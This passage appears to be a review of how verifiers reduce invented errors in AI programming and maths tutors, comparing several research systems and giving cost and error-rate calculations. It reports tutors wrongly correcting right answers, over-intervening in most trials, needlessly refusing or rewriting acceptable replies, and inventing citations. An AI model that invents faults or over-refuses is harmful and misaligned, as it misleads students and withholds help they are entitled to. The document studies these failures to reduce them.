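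TreeInstruct never has to find a bug, because its input includes the correct program, a description of every bug and the fix for each one. The perfect score for listing what the student has to do therefore measures how well GPT-4 turns known bugs into steps, not how well it diagnoses them. If a description is wrong, every question in the tree may lead the student toward a fault that isn't there. If the student's program is already correct, there is no bug to describe, and the method has no step for deciding that nothing is wrong.

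The simulated student, a version of Mistral 7B, often suggested wrong fixes or tried to repair bugs that did not exist. Having the list of known fixes helps the Verifier reject these suggestions, although comparing fixes was its least accurate task.

Program analysis can also provide evidence for judging a student's answer. *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2026) describes a chatbot that asks students to explain their own code. Its "Verifier Agent" compares each explanation with facts from the program analysis. If a student claims that a loop visits every number, for example, the analysis can supply the positions it really visits. The model then doesn't have to infer what the program does, though it still has to interpret the student's wording.

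### Choosing among several replies

The verifier in TRAVER ranks the tutor's possible replies instead of judging the student. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents*, designed this tutor to help students write a new piece of code for an existing project. The tutor has the steps of a reference solution and descriptions of the existing code that the solution uses. At each turn, it does the following:

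1. It estimates which of these steps and pieces of code the student already understands. This is called knowledge tracing.
2. It generates several replies that address the gaps.
3. The verifier gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, and the tutor sends the one with the highest score.

The verifier is a version of Mistral 7B trained on conversations with simulated students. Its target score for turn t, out of T turns, is

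vₜ = max(vₜ₋₁ + wₜ, 0), where wₜ = (1 − vₜ₋₁) / (T − t + 1) × (2oₜ − 1).

The score starts at v₀ = 0. The value of oₜ is 1 if the reply contributed to the student's eventual success and 0 otherwise. The researchers determined success by testing the code the student wrote after the conversation.

If a conversation has four turns and every reply counts as contributing to success, the target scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the student fails and none of the replies counts, all four targets are 0. The calculation does not include whether a reply is true. If the third reply contained an invented error but the student succeeded anyway, its target could still be 0.75. The verifier can learn to avoid false replies only to the extent that they tend to lead to failure.

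Wang and colleagues tested the tutor on 100 Python tasks with an automatic procedure called DICT. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, played students with three levels of knowledge about the project. Each conversation lasted up to eight turns. The student kept only the last 60 words of any reply longer than that, to imitate limited memory. A separate model decided when to stop, because the tutors tended to end the conversation too early. The student then wrote the code, and the software ran it on unit tests.

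With GPT-4o as the tutor, the average pass rates were:

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No tutoring | 21.2% |
| GPT-4o with ordinary instructions | 38.7% |
| TreeInstruct | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o revising its own replies | 40.6% |
| TRAVER without the verifier | 39.8% |
| TRAVER without knowledge tracing | 41.7% |
| TRAVER | 43.7% |
| Student receives all the tutor's information directly | 51.9% |

The verifier added 3.9 percentage points to TRAVER's result. This gain is uncertain because the published margins overlap (±1.3 points with the verifier and ±3.2 without it). The verifier also seemed to help Llama 3.1 70B, whose pass rate rose from 35.1% to 39.3% as possible replies per turn increased from 1 to 20.

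More replies don't help if they all contain the same invented error. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the students were writing new code and the researchers measured only whether their final code worked.

### Deciding whether to accept an answer

A tutor also has to recognize when the student needs no correction. *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) gives an example in which SocraticLM, an earlier mathematics tutor, failed to do so. The problem asked for the cost of printing and binding ten copies of a 400-page manuscript, including 8% tax. The student correctly answered $270. SocraticLM replied that the student seemed to have left out the tax, and the student changed the answer to $250, the cost before tax.

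DICE, the tutor that Pal and colleagues developed, chooses what to do before it writes a reply. It can accept the answer and move on, or choose one of five interventions, such as correcting the arithmetic or asking for a justification. To find out which interventions are useful, the researchers had a simulated student continue after each one and also after the tutor simply moved on. A judge model scored the student's progress from 0 to 1. The value of an intervention is the difference:

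intervention value = average progress with the intervention − average progress without it

Nearly half of the interventions in the tutoring data had a value of zero or less. DICE gives these little or no weight in training. One version also intervenes only when the best intervention is clearly more likely to be the right choice than accepting the answer. The researchers set the threshold at 1.28 times as likely.

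A tutor over-intervenes when it steps in although the student is already right. This includes inventing errors, like the one about the tax, but also making harmless requests for an explanation. When the tutors worked on one problem at a time, the three versions of DICE had over-intervention rates between 0.2% and 2.0%, compared with 19.0% to 67.3% for four other tutors.

DICE still had a false-acceptance rate of 33.5% to 38.6%, even though the researchers had included the reference answer in the training input of the model that chooses the action. For longer sessions with three related problems, they therefore added a verifier that runs only when the tutor chooses to accept an answer. It compares the answer with the reference and classifies it as correct, incorrect or unclear. If the result is incorrect or unclear, the tutor asks the student to justify the answer. A final answer that doesn't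 exactly match the reference counts as unclear, however the verifier classified it.

With both checks, DICE never accepted a wrong final answer. It accepted wrong answers at a rate of 3.2% without the exact-match rule and 29.1% without the verifier. Removing the verifier probably disabled the rule too, since the rule alone should have blocked most of these answers. The rule blocks the same answers that the measure counts, so the zero rate is less impressive than it looks. The verifier lengthened sessions from 10.9 to 11.9 turns, but students solved all three problems in 56.4% of sessions, up from 52.0%. A small model simulated all the students.

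This verifier prevents the mathematical equivalent of a missed bug, but not an invented error, because it doesn't run when the tutor wrongly decides to correct a right answer. A programming tutor would also need tests instead of exact matching, since two correct programs can look different.

Stronger models also intervene too readily. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as teachers and watched a student's work appear in small pieces. They intervened in more than 90% of trials, often when the student would have reached the right answer alone. In the paper's Oracle condition, models intervened in less than 3% of such cases, which suggests that they hold back when they have good information about whether the student will succeed.

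### Combining test results with the conversation

A student can have a working program without understanding why it works. For example, the student with the early-stopping loop might try different end points until the tests pass and still believe that `range` includes its end point. Another student may explain `range` correctly but have a typo in the code.

*SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) therefore tracks the code and the conversation separately. The tutor begins with a teaching plan that lists what the student has to understand and repair. Whenever the student proposes new code, the software runs it on the tests. The tutor also judges the student's latest message and marks any objectives in the plan that the student has demonstrated. Students may fix bugs in any order, so they can complete a later objective before an earlier one. The conversation ends only when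 the program passes every test and the student has demonstrated every objective.

This makes the plan's accuracy very important. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to write the plans and conduct the conversations. Although the model had the correct program when it wrote each plan, 41 of its 52 usable plans contained a technical error. Suppose the plan for `largest` includes "add a check for an empty list", even though the exercise rules out empty lists. The tutor would keep asking about this invented error after the student's program passed every test, because the objective would still be incomplete.

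Kopytskyi and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. To assess the conversations separately, they used plans that GPT-4o had written and GPT-5.6 Luna had approved. With these plans, SocraticRepair gave the solution away too early in 1.9% of its turns, compared with 7.4% for GPT-4o as the tutor, and asked better questions. But its technical correctness was slightly lower, at 1.79 out of 2 compared with 1.86. A model assigned these scores, and one undergraduate who checked 40 turns mostly agreed with it.

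SocraticRepair and TreeInstruct started with faulty programs, while TRAVER's students had not yet written any code. None of these programming tutors therefore had to respond to a student whose program was already correct. The table shows what the verifier or equivalent check in each system covers and an important mistake that it can leave in place:

| System | What it checks | Evidence | Mistake that can remain |
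|---|---|---|---|
| Daheim and colleagues | The student's solution | A reference solution, if available | A false claim in the reply, even after a right assessment |
| TreeInstruct, by Kargupta and colleagues | The student's answers, understanding and proposed fixes | Known bugs and fixes | Questions based on a wrong bug description |
| TRAVER, by Wang and colleagues | The tutor's possible replies | Learned predictions of whether a reply will lead to success | A false claim in a reply with a high score |
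| DICE, by Pal and colleagues | The decision to accept an answer | The reference answer | An invented error when the tutor decides to intervene |
| SocraticRepair, by Kopytskyi and colleagues | The student's code and progress through the plan | Test results and the student's messages | An invented error in the plan |

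## Using verifiers in a course

An instructor who sets up a tutor has to decide which claims to check, what students see when a check fails, and how much delay and cost to accept. These choices depend on how many students already have correct programs, because the same tutor can be reliable early in an exercise and wrong more than half the time near the end.

### How likely a reported bug is to be real

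Let p be the share of submitted programs that are faulty, r the false-rejection rate and a the false-acceptance rate. The tutor correctly rejects a share p(1 − a) of all programs and wrongly rejects a share (1 − p)r. The share of rejected programs that really are faulty is therefore

p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r).

The table applies this to two false-rejection rates from Farrag's code review experiment, one before and one after settling the disputed labels. The false-acceptance rate is 0.8% in both columns.

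| Share of programs that are faulty | Real bug reports at 16.0% false rejection | Real bug reports at 5.9% false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 86% | 94% |
| 30% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |

If 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, then at the higher rate the tutor rejects 99 of the faulty programs and 144 of the 900 correct ones, so most of its bug reports are false. For 95% of the reports to be true, the false-rejection rate would have to be below about 0.6%.

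For a single student, p is the chance that the current program still has a fault. A failed test raises p to almost 100%, and passing every test lowers it sharply. Suppose half of all programs are faulty and the tests catch 90% of those. Of 100 programs, 55 pass, and five of these are faulty. If the model then reviews the 55, catching all five faulty programs but wrongly rejecting 16% of the correct ones, it rejects eight correct programs along with the five faulty ones. The real result may well be worse, because a bug that the tests miss is probably also harder for the model to find.

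A tutor should therefore become more cautious as the student nears a correct program. While tests are failing, a plausible hint is a reasonable risk. Once they all pass, the tutor should report a fault only if it can produce an input, allowed by the exercise, that makes the program give a wrong result. A bad fix at that stage can also break a working program.

If an exercise has no tests, the tutor could first ask the model only whether the program is correct, then request a diagnosis if the model rejects it. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs were faulty, asking for everything at once would wrongly reject two more correct programs than asking only for a verdict. The two-step version was not tested in Farrag's study.

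### Which claims to check

The most useful check is to run the student's program before the model replies. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez propose asking the model for a yes or no on whether the program is correct, comparing the answer with the test results, and withholding the feedback if they disagree.

Researchers evaluated GPT-4 Turbo on 514 programs that students had written in exams. By the published rates, it rejected about 37% of the 276 correct programs and accepted about 9% of the 238 faulty ones, so comparing its verdicts with test results would have blocked a lot of bad feedback. But this comparison can't check the details of the feedback when the model and the tests both find the program faulty. Depending on the exercise, about 20% to 42% of the feedback on faulty programs mentioned a problem that did not exist.

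The tutor should therefore also check each fault it plans to mention. This is easier if it mentions only one at a time. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez argue that feedback doesn't have to be complete, because students usually improve a program step by step.

Some requirements need a separate check because ordinary tests don't cover them. One of the exam exercises asked students to count the ones in a sorted list of zeros and ones, and to save time by using the sorted order. A program that looks at every number gives the right answer but breaks this requirement. If the software blocked every complaint about a program that passes its tests, it would also block the justified complaint that this program doesn't use the sorted order. The instructor could catch such programs by adding a test with a very long list and a time limit.

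### What to do when a check fails

The best response depends on what the software has established:

| Result of the checks | What the student could see |
|---|---|
| The program fails a test, and so does the proposed fix | A new hint if a second attempt passes, otherwise the failed test |
| The program fails a test, but the cause is uncertain | The failed test and a neutral question |
| The program passes every test, and there is no valid counterexample | A message that the program passed every test |
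| There are no tests, or they conflict with the requirement | An answer from a teacher |

Generating a new reply when the verifier rejects a diagnosis can lower precision. In an earlier example, a verifier that accepted 90% of the right diagnoses and 30% of the wrong ones raised precision from 80% to 92%, with 78% coverage. If the tutor tries once more after each rejection, and 80% of the new diagnoses are right, coverage rises to 95% and precision stays the same. But the rejected diagnoses probably come mostly from difficult programs. If only 40% of the new diagnoses are right, coverage rises to 90% and precision falls to 89%. Each further attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong diagnosis, so one retry is a sensible limit, preferably with new evidence such as a failed test.

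A neutral question does not assume the code is wrong. For example, a tutor can ask "What should your function return for [3, 4, 9], and what does it return?" about both the correct `largest` function and the one that stops too early.

Showing the test result alone is safe if the test is right, but it gives students less help. In the course that Heickal and Lan studied, some failed submissions received only the usual pass or fail results. The next submission passed more tests in 31.4% of these cases, compared with 34.5% after an AI hint. The differences between the types of feedback were not significant, but students who received hints did better over a whole exercise. The test result is therefore a reasonable substitute for a single doubtful hint, though a poor substitute for all hints.

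A tutor can also pass the question to a person. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a system in which students can request feedback from an instructor when an AI hint falls short. To do so, students must notice that something is wrong, and many don't. The dashboard in *ClassAid* (2026) instead shows the instructor the AI's replies in real time, so the instructor can step in without waiting for a request.

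Saying nothing is rarely the best choice, because a student may take silence as approval. If the tutor refuses too often, students may also go back to a general chatbot with no checks.

### Delay, cost and strictness

Running a short program usually takes a fraction of a second, but checks that use models can need far more computation. The simulated-student check by Phung and colleagues requires 31 model outputs for each attempt at a hint, or 93 for three attempts. The software can generate many of these at the same time, so the delay grows less than the amount of computation.

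A stricter verifier has a different cost, which is that it blocks more good replies. Hossain and colleagues measured this for EduGuard, the tutor that compares its claims with course material. Its threshold is the largest share of unsupported claims that a reply may contain. Over-refusal is the share of acceptable replies that the tutor needlessly refused or rewrote:

| Threshold | Hallucination | Over-refusal | Correct replies |
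|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 0.15 | 4.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| 0.20 (default) | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 0.25 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| 0.30 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Moving from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers hallucination by about one percentage point but nearly doubles over-refusal. The default has the highest share of correct replies, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty (the 95% confidence interval at 0.20 runs from 87.6% to 92.4%).

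These settings are also less finely graded than they look. If one claim in a five-claim reply is unsupported, the unsupported share is 0.20, so the two strictest settings reject the reply and the other three accept it. An instructor who mainly wants to prevent invented errors would do better to require support for the diagnosis, whatever the threshold for the rest of the reply.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a pilot with 10 undergraduates. Each student solved one task with EduGuard and a similar one with a GPT-4o mini tutor:

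| Measure | GPT-4o mini tutor | EduGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Score before tutoring | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| Score after tutoring | 74.2% | 81.2% |
| Overreliance on the tutor | 38.0% | 17.0% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.48 |

The results favor EduGuard, but the confidence intervals for the final scores overlap. The pilot also can't show that the verifier caused the better results, because EduGuard uses another model, searches the course material and limits how much of the solution it reveals. Hossain and colleagues say that the tutor isn't ready for use without supervision.

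### A deployed tutor that limits what the model may say

Yusuf Pisan's *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor for two university courses on data structures. When the instructor turns on code execution, a sandbox compiles the student's program, runs it on tests and returns the results as facts. The model may explain them to the student but may not decide for itself whether the program is correct. This should prevent the tutor from calling a program wrong when it passes every test, but the model could still explain a real failure incorrectly.

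A program that doesn't use a language model sets the maximum amount of help for each reply, on an eight-level scale from encouragement to a complete solution. Another program removes solution code that goes beyond the limit. If a reply is risky, for example because the student is asking about code, a second model judges it and can allow it, block it or send it back for revision. The tutor can revise once, and if the new reply still contains forbidden code, the student sees a prepared message.

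Pisan treats unnecessary revisions as a fault in the tutor. The judge may ask for revisions to at most 5% of the replies to honest requests for help with code. In the first test, it asked for revisions to 43%. One cause was an instruction to support every claim about the course with course material, which led the tutor to invent citations when the search found nothing relevant. The judge also flagged a true statement about C++ because it was not in the course material. After several changes, no honest request led to a revision.

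Each test cost less than a dollar and used about two dozen scripted messages, which is too few to establish a rate below 5%. Even if all 24 messages had been honest requests, a tutor with a true revision rate of 12% would show no revisions about 5% of the time.

The tests also measured whether the tutor withheld answers, not whether it invented errors. The judge receives the rules, the draft reply and the course material but never the student's message, so that a student can't manipulate the judge. If the code is in that message, the judge can't check whether the bug the tutor reports exists. At low levels of help, the tutor may only point to the area and ask a leading question, without naming the bug. If the bug is invented, the student then has no specific claim to test.

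### Human checking and instructor-written feedback

The most thorough check is to have a person read every reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this in mathematics lessons at five UK secondary schools. Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted 3,617 messages to students. Seventeen experienced tutors approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it.

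The tutors approved 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. After the trial, they reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or replaced and found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM asked whether a student was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to 3. In another, LearnLM attributed the answer "Certain" to a student who had chosen "Impossible".

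The true number may be higher, because nobody rechecked the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved unchanged. The task was also easier than debugging, because the questions were multiple-choice and LearnLM received the right answer and an explanation of the student's misconception. Every session began with a wrong answer, so the trial doesn't show how often LearnLM would find fault with correct work.

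Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had found the answer, and some students became frustrated. The same could happen in a programming course if the tutor responded to every failed check with a neutral question.

In a small simulation after the trial, tutors handled about 41 supervised sessions an hour, compared with 35 when they wrote every message themselves. The estimated cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86, including less than half a penny for the model. Ten sessions each for 200 students would therefore cost about £1,720, nearly all of it for the tutors' time. *ValiAssist* (2026) tries to get more use from this kind of work by turning an instructor's correction of one piece of feedback into a rule that the instructor can examine and apply to other submissions.

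Another option is to show students only feedback that an instructor has written. *An Explainable AI Assistant for Introductory Programming Education* (Hoq, Pitts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Insight, that works this way. For each exercise, the instructor writes several faulty programs, marks the errors and explains each misconception. A small neural network searches the student's program for similar code. If the match is close enough, the student sees the instructor's explanation; otherwise, the student gets no feedback.

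Two experts checked the method on 169 faulty programs for one exercise. The matched feedback was right in 63% of cases and wrong in 23%, and the other 14% received none. When GPT-4o then checked each match, the share of wrong feedback fell to 1.2%. But even if GPT-4o kept every correct match, about 36% of the cases would receive no feedback.

Instructor-written feedback can still describe an error that isn't in the program if the system shows it to the wrong student. For example, an explanation of why `range(1, len(xs) - 1)` misses the last number is wrong for a program that uses `range(1, len(xs))`. Insight's network also has to classify each program as correct or faulty. Its published averages imply that it labeled roughly 30% of the correct programs for this exercise as faulty, compared with about 25% for GPT-4o. Running the tests first would avoid most of these mistakes.

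Students gave Insight lukewarm ratings when they used it in class. Of the 69 who answered a survey, 45.5% agreed that its suggestions were useful for revising their work, and 53.6% wanted to keep using it. The instructor had written only five faulty examples for the exercise, so many students may have made mistakes that the system did not cover.

### Measuring invented errors before launch

Published figures from other courses, such as the large one at Berkeley, can't replace a local test. They mostly cover feedback on programs that had already failed a test, so they don't include a false-rejection rate.

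To measure this rate, the instructor needs correct programs as well as faulty ones. Last year's submissions are a good source because, unlike a reference program, they include unusual solutions. The test should cover the whole system, including its verifiers, and use questions that students ask, such as "is this right?" and "what's wrong with my code?"

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez propose a method that reduces the work. Software compares the model's verdicts with the test results, which is enough to rule out a poor model quickly. A person then has to read only the feedback on programs that both the model and the tests found faulty, which was 217 of the 514 cases for GPT-4 Turbo. The automatic comparison alone misses some bad feedback. On one exercise, it showed that at least 3.4% of GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on faulty programs failed to identify a real error, but the true figure was 11.8%.

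The more correct programs a test includes, the lower the rate of invented errors it can confirm. If a tutor invents errors in 3% of correct programs, a test with 100 of them will show no invented errors about 5% of the time. To confirm a rate below 0.6%, the limit calculated earlier for when 10% of programs are faulty, the instructor would need to test about 500 correct programs and find no invented errors. Near-identical solutions to one exercise add little, because the model is likely to treat them all the same way.

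The instructor should also run each program through the tutor several times. When Farrag's models answered the same request twice, the verdict changed in only 2.6% of 3,341 cases, but about one in six wrong rejections became acceptances on the second try. A single trial can therefore miss programs that the tutor rejects only sometimes, and a student who asks several times may still see the invented error.

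Finally, someone has to settle the doubtful labels. When the tutor rejects a program labeled correct, that person should look for an input that the requirement allows and run the program on it to see whether the alleged fault appears. For example, if the requirement excludes empty lists, a correct `largest` function keeps its label even if it crashes on one. But if the function returns 0 for [-3, -1], it should be labeled faulty, and the instructor should add that list to the course's tests. If the requirement is unclear, the instructor should clarify it before students see the exercise.

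The same person should also examine some of the programs the tutor accepted. Checking only rejected programs can lower the measured false-rejection rate, but it can't reveal bugs missed by both the tutor and the tests.
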